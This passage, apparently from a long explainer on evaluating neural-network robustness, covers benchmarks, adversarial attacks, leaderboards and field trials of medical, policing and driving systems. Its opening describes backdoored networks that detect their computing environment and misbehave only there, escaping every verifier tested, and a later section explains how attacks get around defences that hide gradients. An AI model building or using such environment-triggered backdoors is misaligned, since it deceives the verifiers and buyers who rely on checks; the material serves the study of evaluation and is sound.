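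This is a simplified version of the backdoors in Szász and colleagues' work, which detect the precision or the order of the calculations in a particular computing environment and change the network's behaviour only there. None of the verifiers they tested detected the backdoors. Some of these verifiers carefully account for their own rounding errors, but they bound the result of exact arithmetic, which differs from what the deployed network computes. On parallel hardware, the order of additions can vary from run to run, and Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound in that case. The attack requires control over the network's design, so it mainly concerns companies that buy networks from others.

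The VNN-COMP organisers had a related problem with their scoring. In earlier years they allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that broke the limits slightly. One tool could then prove a property while another submitted a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 a counterexample has to satisfy the input limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required range by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in such borderline cases depends on the software that runs the network.

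Researchers are also trying to extend the proofs to the arithmetic that computers actually use, as in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). Another option is to change the network to use fixed-point numbers, which always keep the same number of decimal places. The rounding error then has a known limit, and Szász and colleagues consider practically sound verification possible. The car would have to run the same fixed-point network that the engineers verified.

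## Benchmarks and attack-based tests

Verifiers cannot yet handle the largest commercial networks, so most published evidence about robustness comes from benchmarks, in which researchers compare systems on a shared task. A benchmark's designers choose the task, such as naming the object in a photograph, and collect data with known answers. They then specify the perturbations, write a rule that combines thousands of answers into one score, and rank the systems by score.

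### Fifteen corruptions at five strengths

ImageNet-C is the best-known test of robustness to bad image quality. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, using software to apply 15 kinds of corruption to the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, changes of brightness, changes of contrast, stretching, coarse pixels and JPEG compression. Each comes in five severities, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train their networks on these corruptions, because the benchmark should measure how well a network handles corruptions that were not in its training data.

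Fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so a plain average of the error rates would mostly reflect the hardest corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate for corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error of a network $f$ is

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

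ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network than AlexNet, has a corruption error of 66% for fog, so it makes about two thirds as many errors in fog as AlexNet does. Its mean corruption error over all 15 corruptions is 76.7%.

That looks like progress in robustness, but ResNet-50 also makes only 55% as many errors as AlexNet on undamaged photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich calculated a second score that subtracts each network's ordinary error rate first, and on that score robustness had barely changed. Plain accuracies show the same thing. They come from the documentation of RobustBench, a public collection of tested networks maintained by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues:

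| Network | Undamaged images | Average over ImageNet-C | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 56.2% | 21.1% | 35.1 points |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.7% | 39.5% | 37.2 points |
| DeiT-B, trained for robustness (2022) | 81.4% | 67.6% | 13.8 points |

The big improvement came after 2019. DeiT-B still leads this table, but the newest entries date from 2022, so the table provides little information about the networks of 2025 and 2026.

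The choice of score can change how two networks rank. VGG-19 makes fewer errors than ResNet-18 on undamaged photographs (27.6% against 30.2%) but has a higher mean corruption error (88.9% against 84.7%). An average over 15 corruptions and five severities also does not show the maker of the stop-sign camera how thick the fog can get before the detector fails. Awadid and Robert describe an industrial procedure that is more useful here. If a network narrowly misses its tolerance, the engineer weakens the perturbation step by step until the network passes, to find the strongest perturbation it can handle.

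A good score on ImageNet-C is evidence of robustness only to the corruptions it contains. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) points out that it has no occlusions, translations or rotations. It therefore does not test whether a detector can recognise a sign behind a branch. Its fog is a randomly generated cloud pattern laid over the image, while real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. A later benchmark, ImageNet-3DCC, uses the geometry of the scene to make the corruptions more realistic. Croce and colleagues added it partly to check whether networks had become too specialised to the original 15 corruptions.

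### New photographs and new places

Other benchmarks use real photographs instead of software. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new photographs, following the original ImageNet team's procedure as closely as they could so that only the pictures would differ. Yet the networks' accuracy on this new test set, ImageNetV2, was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the old one. The networks ranked in nearly the same order on both tests.

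The newest networks did not lose the most accuracy, which suggests that years of competition had not tuned the networks to the old test set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to how the new images had been chosen. Recht's team had matched the two sets by how often crowd workers agreed with an image's label, but had estimated each agreement rate from only a few workers. These noisy estimates made some images look easier than they were, and the matching let too many of them into the new set. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

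WILDS, a collection of ten datasets by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), tests how well models handle changes that occur naturally, such as a new hospital, a new wildlife camera or a later year of satellite pictures. On a dataset for detecting tumours in images of lymph-node tissue, networks trained in the standard way were 93.2% accurate on images from the hospitals that supplied the training data and 70.3% accurate on images from another hospital. The Epic sepsis model had a similar problem when it moved between hospitals, but WILDS lets all research teams test their methods on the same change of hospital.

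### Attacks as tests

Corruption benchmarks measure average performance under noise that was not chosen to fool a particular network. In an attack-based test, the tester looks for the worst case by setting a limit $\varepsilon$ on the change to each pixel value and searching, for each image, for a change within that limit that makes the network err. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every permitted change.

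Most attacks use the gradient, which shows how a small increase in each input value would affect the network's error. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the tester repeats the step

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x_k + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_k), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $L$ measures how wrong the network's answer is, given the correct label $y$. The step moves every input value by $\eta$ in the direction that increases $L$, and $\Pi$ moves any value that has gone past the limit back to it.

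The two-unit network from the section on formal methods shows how an attack can succeed or fail. Its output is $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, which should stay above 0. Suppose each input may change by up to 0.3 and the attack takes steps of 0.1.

- From (0.6, 0.5), the gradient favours raising $x_1$ and lowering $x_2$. After three steps the attack reaches (0.9, 0.2), where $y$ is −0.3, which is a real failure.
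- From (0.4, 0.5), the second unit is off, so the gradient favours lowering both inputs. After three steps the attack reaches (0.1, 0.2), where $y$ is 0.3, and it can go no further. But the permitted point (0.7, 0.2) gives $y = -0.1$.

The second attack failed although a counterexample existed, so an unsuccessful attack does not prove that a network is robust. A successful attack proves that the network fails on that image. If an attack leaves 73% of the images correctly classified, the true robust accuracy is therefore at most 73%, and a better attack can only lower that figure. Certification gives a lower bound. For one small, provably robust network, RobustBench lists 32.64% accuracy under attack and 32.24% proved, so the true robust accuracy is known to within 0.40 percentage points.

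### Defences that only stopped the attack

Testing a defence with a weak attack overstates the defence's strength, and developers often made this mistake. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves from its starting point. The measured robust accuracy will be excellent, but the network is as easy to fool as before if the attacker makes changes large enough to cross from one level to the next.

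Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this problem obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), and developed three techniques to get around it. For example, if a defence includes a rounding step, the attacker can run the defence as normal but calculate the gradient as if the rounding were not there. If a defence makes random changes to the image, the attacker can average the gradient over many of them. They tried the techniques on nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, and circumvented seven. The developers of those defences had reported their results honestly, but had measured resistance to weaker attacks rather than robustness. The safeguards of language models have the same problem, since surviving known attacks does not show that they will survive new ones.

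### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Testers could design a special attack for every defence, but this is slow and depends on their skill. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and differ in how they measure error. A third searches for the smallest change to the input that produces a chosen wrong answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses the network's outputs but not its gradients, so hiding the gradients is not enough to stop it.

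The attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. An image counts as robustly classified only if every attack fails on it. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues with 50 photographs, the network classified 46 correctly before any attack. The first PGD variant fooled it on 19 of these and the second on one more, leaving 26 of the 50, or 52%. A simple PGD attack had given 58%.

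*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard built around this test. Attacks may change each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels for the small CIFAR photographs and up to 4 for ImageNet. The organisers run the attacks themselves instead of accepting the developers' figures. They exclude networks with gradients that are zero almost everywhere, networks that behave randomly and networks that solve an optimisation problem for each input, because standard attacks are unreliable against these. The exclusions make the ranking more trustworthy but narrower, since randomness can improve robustness, as in randomised smoothing.

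AutoAttack is still only one search, so the organisers also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks. The leaderboard shows both results. These are some of its entries for CIFAR-10:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0% | 0% |
| Early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
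| Stable Neural ODE (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Leader: a large adversarially trained network (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |

In adversarial training, developers attack the network during training and teach it the correct answers for the altered images. The top-ranked network was also trained on 300 million synthetic images. The best robust accuracy has risen by almost 30 points since 2018, but even the top-ranked network fails on about a quarter of the images when each pixel value may change by about 3% of its range. On ImageNet, where each pixel value may change by half as much, the best robust accuracy is 59.68%.

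MeanSparse, an addition to a finished network, shows how a standard test can mislead once developers can design for it. In three cases it raised a network's AutoAttack score, but a stronger attack adapted to MeanSparse brought the score below its original level. The current CIFAR-10 leader rose from 73.71% to 75.28% with MeanSparse, then fell to 73.10% under the adapted attack. Another CIFAR-10 network went from 71.07% to 72.08% and then to 68.94%. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a version of the task with 100 classes, the score went from 42.67% to 44.78% and then to 42.25%.

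Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, ranks the same networks by AutoAttack alone and therefore puts MeanSparse first. He mainly studies how much clean accuracy developers give up for robustness, which also depends on what the robust network is compared with. The most robust CIFAR-10 network with the common WideResNet-28-10 design has a clean accuracy of 92.16%. This is 2.6 points below the undefended network of the same design on RobustBench, 3.8 below the figure Bunzel takes from the design's original paper and 7.3 below the best CIFAR-10 classifier of any kind. Across the 41 CIFAR-10 networks that Bunzel could compare with an undefended network of exactly the same design, the average loss of clean accuracy under the 8/255 limit was 7.9 points.

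Bunzel notes that the newest network in RobustBench dates from 2024. Progress on this leaderboard has either stalled or moved elsewhere, and we cannot determine which from the table alone.

### Strong under attack, weak in fog

The networks at the top of an attack leaderboard are not necessarily the ones to put in a car. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with the heaviest fog from the CIFAR version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark:

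| Network | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy in heavy fog |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 74.4% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, 2019 | 49.3% | 38.8% |
| Rice and colleagues, 2020 | 53.4% | 22.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 59.5% | 31.1% |

The undefended network performs worst under attack but best in fog, by a wide margin. A plausible explanation is that adversarial training makes a network rely on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog washes out, instead of fine detail, which an attacker can easily alter.

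Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which often improves CIFAR-10 accuracy averaged over all the corruptions. Three adversarially trained networks score between 77% and 83% on that average, compared with 73% for the undefended network. On ImageNet-C, however, one adversarially trained network scores 36.1%, below the 39.5% of an ordinary ResNet-50. If a supplier reports only "robust accuracy", the buyer cannot tell whether adversarial training has raised or lowered accuracy on corrupted images.

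### Face recognition on hidden photographs

RobustBench and ImageNet-C use public test images, so a developer can tune a network to them, deliberately or not. In its face-recognition evaluations, NIST avoids this by running submitted software on photographs the developers have never seen, including visa photographs and police mugshots.

In the simplest task, the software compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. A false positive could let an impostor through a border gate, while a false negative would stop a legitimate traveller. Developers could improve one error rate while worsening the other by moving the cut-off, so NIST fixes the false positive rate, for instance at one in a million comparisons, and reports the false negative rate at that cut-off. Such a small rate can be tested because photographs of 10,000 people form about 50 million pairs of different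 people, though pairs that share a photograph are not independent.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, used this set-up to test whether error rates differ between groups of people. They ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, and sometimes by more, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. With a factor of 100, a cut-off that gives one group a false positive rate of one in a million gives another group a rate of one in 10,000, a difference that the vendor's headline figure would not show.

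Sequestering has a cost. Outsiders can't inspect the photographs or look for wrong labels, so they have to trust NIST to have done it.

### When the rules decide the winner

Even with good data, the rules for turning scores into ranks can determine the winner. Suppose two programs outline tumours in three scans and receive a score between 0 and 1 for each scan. Program A scores 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30, and program B scores 0.85, 0.85 and 0.80. B wins on the average score, 0.83 to 0.70. If the organisers rank the programs on each scan and then average the ranks, A wins because it did better on two of the three. Neither rule is a mistake, but a hospital that worries about the occasional disastrous outline should prefer B.

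*Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) examined 150 competitions with 549 tasks. It found that rankings often changed with the test cases, the ranking method and the experts who drew the reference outlines. If the organisers ignored missing results, a team could also improve its average by submitting nothing for the scans on which it did worst. In a reanalysis of 56 tasks, 25% of the 419 losing algorithms could have come first in this way, and in 9% of the tasks every participant could have won.

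A technical detail can also change a ranking. In May 2022, Croce and colleagues found that their software had been enlarging and cropping ImageNet-C images that were already the right size. When they removed this step, the top two networks swapped places.

Some differences are also too small to show reliably which network is more robust. The top two ImageNet networks score 59.68% and 59.56% under attack, a difference of six images in a test of 5,000. On CIFAR-10, with 10,000 test images, the leader is 0.6 points ahead of MeanSparse. If we treat the two results as separate samples, the 95% margin of error for that difference is about 1.2 points, so new photographs could easily reverse the order. A paired analysis might separate the two networks, but it needs the results for each image, not just the percentages on a leaderboard.

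### Errors in the answer key

A benchmark can also mark correct answers as wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in ten popular test sets were wrong, and at least 6% in the ImageNet validation set. Software found suspicious labels, and people then checked them. CIFAR-10 had only 54 doubtful labels out of 10,000. But the best CIFAR-10 classifiers now reach 99.5%, which leaves only 50 apparent errors, so the test can't distinguish a slightly better classifier from one that has learned the mistakes in the labels.

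Label errors in a test set can change the ranking of models as well as their scores. On ImageNet as published, the larger ResNet-50 beats the smaller ResNet-18. Northcutt and colleagues found that ResNet-18 would do better on corrected labels if the originally mislabelled images made up about 6 percentage points more of the test set. Large networks are better at learning systematic labelling mistakes, which raises their scores on a test set with the same mistakes.

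Tests with automatic scoring have similar faults. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems on which AI developers compared their models, and a program checks each solution by running tests on the code. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The auditors had picked the problems most likely to be faulty, so this rate does not apply to the whole set, but those 82 problems alone make up about one in six of the 500. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and it no longer considers the benchmark a useful measure of coding ability.

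### What a flawed benchmark can still compare

The usual defence of benchmarks is that a shared test allows a fair comparison even if it is imperfect. If 6% of the labels are wrong and this lowers every network's score by about the same amount, their ranking stays the same. ImageNetV2 is good evidence for this. The new test set was unintentionally harder, and every network lost accuracy, but the ranking hardly changed. Without a common test, every developer would choose their own images and perturbations, and buyers could not compare the results.

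The argument holds only if the flaws affect all systems about equally. The effects are unequal when some models were trained on the test answers, when a defence happens to block the standard attack, or when the best systems are so close to a perfect score that most of their remaining errors come from wrong labels. The comparison is most reliable between systems that have very different scores and that nobody has tuned to the test.

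A shared flaw matters more when the result has to meet an acceptance threshold. If the stop-sign detector must miss fewer than 10% of signs in fog, coming first out of twenty does not show that it is good enough. All twenty could miss more than 10%, or the benchmark's fog could be thinner than the fog on the road.

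## Field trials and observation in use

In a field trial, people use the system in the setting it is meant for. For a driving system, that includes real fog, dirty lenses and other drivers. The bibliography of ISO/IEC's 2021 report lists trials of voice-operated home banking, a robot at a railway station, automated border control at Stansted Airport and software that advises wheat growers when to spray fungicide. Such trials test more than the neural network, since a system with a good network can still fail because its internet connection is slow or its users ignore its answers.

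### Designing a trial

Suppose the makers of the stop-sign camera want to test it on foggy roads. Before the first drive, they write a protocol that states the claim (a false negative rate below 10% in fog with visibility down to 100 metres), the software version, and how they will treat drives on which the camera gives no answer. If they left that last rule until later, they could drop the drives that would weaken their result.

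The choice of trial site determines the conditions under which a system is tested. MDedge reports a US study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary-care practices were too poor to grade, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics. The specialist clinics had trained photographers, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care. A trial at the specialist clinics alone would have greatly underestimated how often photographs from primary care are too poor to grade.

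The choice of users also affects the results of a field trial. A carmaker's own test drivers, for example, know the camera's weak points and may brake early. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory, but volunteers who asked them for help got worse results than with a Google search.

The team also needs a reference truth, an independent record of what was there. Surveyors can map every stop sign on the route in advance. For a medical system, specialists can judge each image without seeing the system's answer, or doctors can wait to see which patients fall ill.

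A stopping rule determines when the trial ends. The team might stop after 1,000 encounters with a sign in fog, or earlier if the safety driver has braked for more than an agreed number of missed signs. Without such a rule, a team may keep checking the results and stop when they look favourable. If there is no real difference, a team that checks after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as a difference is significant at the 5% level will still report one about 14% of the time.

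### Restricted trials, randomised trials and monitoring

In a restricted trial, a limited group uses the system under supervision. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared its first AI system for diabetic eye disease after a trial with 900 primary-care patients, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Such a trial measures how well the system performs, but it has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the system makes people better off.

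Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon* reports that London's Metropolitan Police claimed, before the formal evaluation, that fixed face-recognition cameras in the borough had reduced local crime by 12%. Crime in one borough rises and falls for many reasons, any of which could have caused a drop after the cameras went up. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients, clinics or town centres get the system. Apart from the system, the groups then differ only by chance, and a confidence interval shows how much of the difference in results chance could explain.

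Monitoring after release covers far more cases than either kind of trial and can pick up rarer failures. It usually lacks a control group, though, and the developer may update the software partway through. The population can also change, sometimes because of the system itself. *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program* used records of Thai patients whom nurses had photographed twice, two years apart. Once doctors had referred the cases found in the first round, the remaining ones were harder to diagnose, and the software's sensitivity fell. A clinic that saw this drop in its monitoring data could easily mistake it for a deterioration in the software.

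### Google's eye-screening system in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina and can blind people with diabetes if doctors do not catch it early. Thailand has about 4.5 million patients and 200 retina specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses used to photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist, who took up to ten weeks to reply. Google's deep-learning system was more than 90% accurate and could in principle give a result in ten minutes.

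Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched and interviewed the nurses who used a deep learning system in 11 clinics. ISO/IEC cites their study, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, as an example of a field trial. The fieldwork took eight months (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

In real-life tests, Google's system for screening patients for diabetic blindness rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any below a quality threshold, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses wasted time retaking or editing pictures. Uploading an image took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic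 blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and one nurse said that her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

An earlier accuracy test on 25,326 photographs from the Thai screening programme used only gradable images, so rejecting images could not lower the software's measured accuracy. Suppose the system gives no answer for a fifth of patients and is correct for 95% of the rest. The usual calculation leaves out the unanswered cases and gives an accuracy of 95%, but only 76% of all patients receive a correct answer.

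The quality threshold was not necessarily wrong. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* reports that individual human readers in an American screening programme considered between 3% and 27% of images ungradable. It also notes that about half of patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease, so there is good reason not to send them all home. The harm in Thailand came largely from what happened after an image was rejected. The researchers therefore amended the protocol during the study so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images and the patient's records before anyone had to travel. This was better for the patients, but it means the referral rates before and after the change come from different procedures.

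A formal performance trial in Thailand, funded by Google and a Bangkok hospital, had much better results. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) analysed 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave its answer immediately, and regional specialists also read every image as a safeguard. A separate panel of retina specialists provided the reference standard.

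| Vision-threatening retinopathy | Deep-learning system | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 91.4% (87.1–95.0) | 84.8% (79.4–90.0) |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 95.4% (94.1–96.7) | 95.5% (94.1–96.7) |

The system caught more cases than the regional specialists, with about the same false positive rate. This is consistent with what Beede and colleagues saw, because the software can read a usable photograph as well as a specialist and still cause delays in a dark room with a slow connection. Every site in the performance trial used the software, so the trial could not show whether the software saved anyone's sight.

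### Live face recognition in London

The Metropolitan Police places cameras in busy streets and uses software to compare each passing face with a watchlist of people it is looking for. If the software finds a match, it alerts an officer, who decides whether the match is credible. If so, colleagues in the street stop the person and check their identity.

The force ran ten test deployments between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, describe the last six, which they watched from the control room and the street. Of 42 alerts that they could analyse, officers rejected 16 on screen. They tried to stop people after the other 26 alerts and lost four of them in the crowd. Of the 22 people they did stop, 8 were the right person and 14 were not. These counts support several very different figures:

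| What the figure describes | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that an identity check confirmed | 8 of 42 | 19% |
| Alerts that officers rejected on screen | 16 of 42 | 38% |
| Stops that turned out to be mistakes | 14 of 22 | 64% |
| Alerts that no identity check confirmed | 34 of 42 | 81% |

The press used the last figure. Davies (2019), in *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police*, reported that 81% of the people flagged "were innocent". But nobody checked the identity of 20 of the 34 people counted as innocent, and Fussey and Murray say only that eight matches were *verifiably* correct. The true share of wrong alerts is between 33% (the 14 proven mistakes) and 81%. The officers' judgement was also poor, since identity checks confirmed only 8 of the 26 matches they had found credible.

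The larger dispute was about which denominator to use. The campaign group Big Brother Watch had claimed in 2018 that 98% of police matches nationwide were false, counting wrong alerts as a share of all alerts. Others argued for counting them as a share of all faces scanned. As with the sepsis alarm, both calculations can be correct when real targets are rare. The first gives 1 minus precision, which matters to an officer about to stop somebody, and the second gives roughly the false positive rate.

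In a recent British Transport Police pilot, cameras scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and produced one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The false alert rate was therefore 100% as a share of alerts, but about 0.0003% as a share of scans.

The Metropolitan Police reports the same rate of 0.0003%. Its cameras scanned more than three million faces and raised ten false alerts in the year to September 2025, according to The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*. The deployments led to 962 arrests in almost the same period, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, no more than about 1% of alerts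 were false. These results are far better than those of 2018 and 2019 by the critics' measure. At the Metropolitan Police's arrest rate, the station cameras should have found around 100 wanted people. Either very few people on the transport police's watchlist walked past, or the cameras missed them, and the published counts don't show which.

Eight of the ten false alerts involved black people. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were black. If 40% were, the chance of eight or more out of ten would be only 1.2%, and it would reach 5% only if the share were about half. The police choose crime hotspots for their cameras, so the share may be well above the London average. A watchlist with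 many black faces would also produce more chance resemblances to black passers-by.

The early deployments were weak as experiments. Fussey and Murray found no clear plan for establishing whether the cameras were useful to the police. The watchlist varied from 306 to 2,401 people and the force changed the cameras partway through, so the results don't describe one system. The force also combined research with real policing, so an officer could see someone as suspicious for walking around the cameras when that person was declining to take part in a study. Fussey and Murray mention a trial in Berlin that avoided this problem by putting volunteers on the watchlist.

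Yet some of the problems would never have appeared in a laboratory. Staff had to assemble the watchlist by hand from several databases, and parts of it were out of date, so the software sometimes correctly recognised a person whose serious offence the courts had already dealt with. In a test on photographs, these matches would have counted as correct.

### The failures that nobody records

Police using facial recognition can count false alerts because they check the people they stop. They do not check people who pass the cameras without triggering an alert, so any wanted people among them go unnoticed and the false negative rate remains unknown. If the force raises the software's cut-off for a match, false alerts become rarer and the published record improves, but the additional misses go unrecorded.

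One remedy is to seed the crowd with people whose identity the testers know. In its early trials the Metropolitan Police monitored the system using a second watchlist, the "blue list", with pictures of officers and technical staff. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, did this on a larger scale with about 400 volunteers. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, reported that at one common setting the software recognised 89% of them. With 10,000 people on the watchlist, it raised a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000.

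At that rate, three million faces would produce 500 false alerts, but the Metropolitan Police counted ten. The force probably uses a stricter cut-off, which should make the software now miss more than 11% of wanted people, unless the software or cameras have improved enough to compensate. Volunteers may also be easier to recognise than suspects, because they have no reason to hide their faces.

Another remedy is to check a random sample of the people the system did not flag. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 patients. The software flags 500, and doctors find the disease in 300 of these. If nobody examines the other 9,500, the sensitivity could be anything up to 100%. The clinic examines a random sample of 500 from this unflagged group and finds the disease in five. This 1% rate suggests that the software missed about 95 cases among the 9,500, which gives a sensitivity of 300/395, or 76%. Because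 the estimate rests on five patients, the 95% interval is wide, from about 58% to 88%.

Sampling unflagged people is impractical for the police. If one passer-by in several thousand is on the watchlist, officers would have to check the identity of tens of thousands of unflagged people to find a handful the system missed.

In medicine, missed cases often become apparent with time. In a study of Google's software for reading mammograms, researchers checked after three months which patients had cancer, according to the newsletter article *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions*. But a slow-growing tumour can take much longer to show.

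### A randomised trial with 100,000 women

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms and followed them for two years. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the usual practice in Europe. In the other group, software scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10.

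Screening with AI found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0, but this alone does not prove that it was better, because some of the extra tumours might never have caused harm. The main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. These include tumours that the radiologists overlooked, so the outcome covers errors that ordinary monitoring leaves out.

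Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept AI-supported screening if its interval cancer rate could be at most 20% higher, and the upper end of the interval is just within that limit. They can therefore claim that AI-supported screening is not appreciably worse, but not that it prevents interval cancers, because the interval includes 1. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

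MASAI shows that a field trial can be as rigorous as a laboratory test. It had a threshold set in advance, a control group and a way of finding missed cancers. It was also expensive and slow, with almost five years between the first screening and the main result. That result applies to one software product, used with one make of mammography equipment by fairly experienced Swedish radiologists. A hospital with a newer version of the software has to judge for itself how much of the result still holds.

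### Automated cars and their human benchmark

The evidence on automated cars comes mostly from monitoring. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), all Waymo employees, analysed 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 in the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports it must file with the US road-safety regulator, and compared its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same types of vehicle, on the same types of road and in the same places.

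The biggest difference was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer such collisions with a reported injury (95% interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer with an airbag deployment (76% to 98%). Across all crashes, the rates of injury, airbag deployment and suspected serious injury were also significantly lower. Waymo did not do significantly worse than the human benchmark in any of 11 types of crash.

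The human crash rate used as a benchmark is harder to establish than Waymo's own record. Human drivers do not report every crash to the police, so the raw statistics make them look safer than they are, and any correction depends on an estimate of the unreported crashes. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so someone choosing between a robotaxi and a sober friend with a new car would want a different comparison. Waymo's 56.7 million miles cover several versions of its software.

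Too few miles have been driven to compare deaths, which would take at least 275 million miles. At the average American rate, human drivers would have caused only about 0.6 deaths over the distance actually driven.

Any trial on the street is hard to repeat. On two consecutive days in Soho in December 2018, the Metropolitan Police used watchlists of the same size and got five alerts on the first day and nine on the second. The difference could easily be chance, but no one can rerun the trial with the same crowd to check.

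Field trials also cannot test conditions that never arise. Waymo drove these miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, where it hardly ever snows. Engineers have to take the cars somewhere colder or simulate snow to find out how they handle it.

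## Judging outputs after the fact, and the dispute over subjectivity

In a posteriori testing, which ISO/IEC classes as an empirical method, assessors judge a system's output after it is produced. Many tasks need this because their correct answers can't all be listed in advance. A sentence, for example, can have dozens of good translations. The stop-sign test didn't need it because somebody had recorded the correct answer for every image before the detector ran.

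### Rating translations

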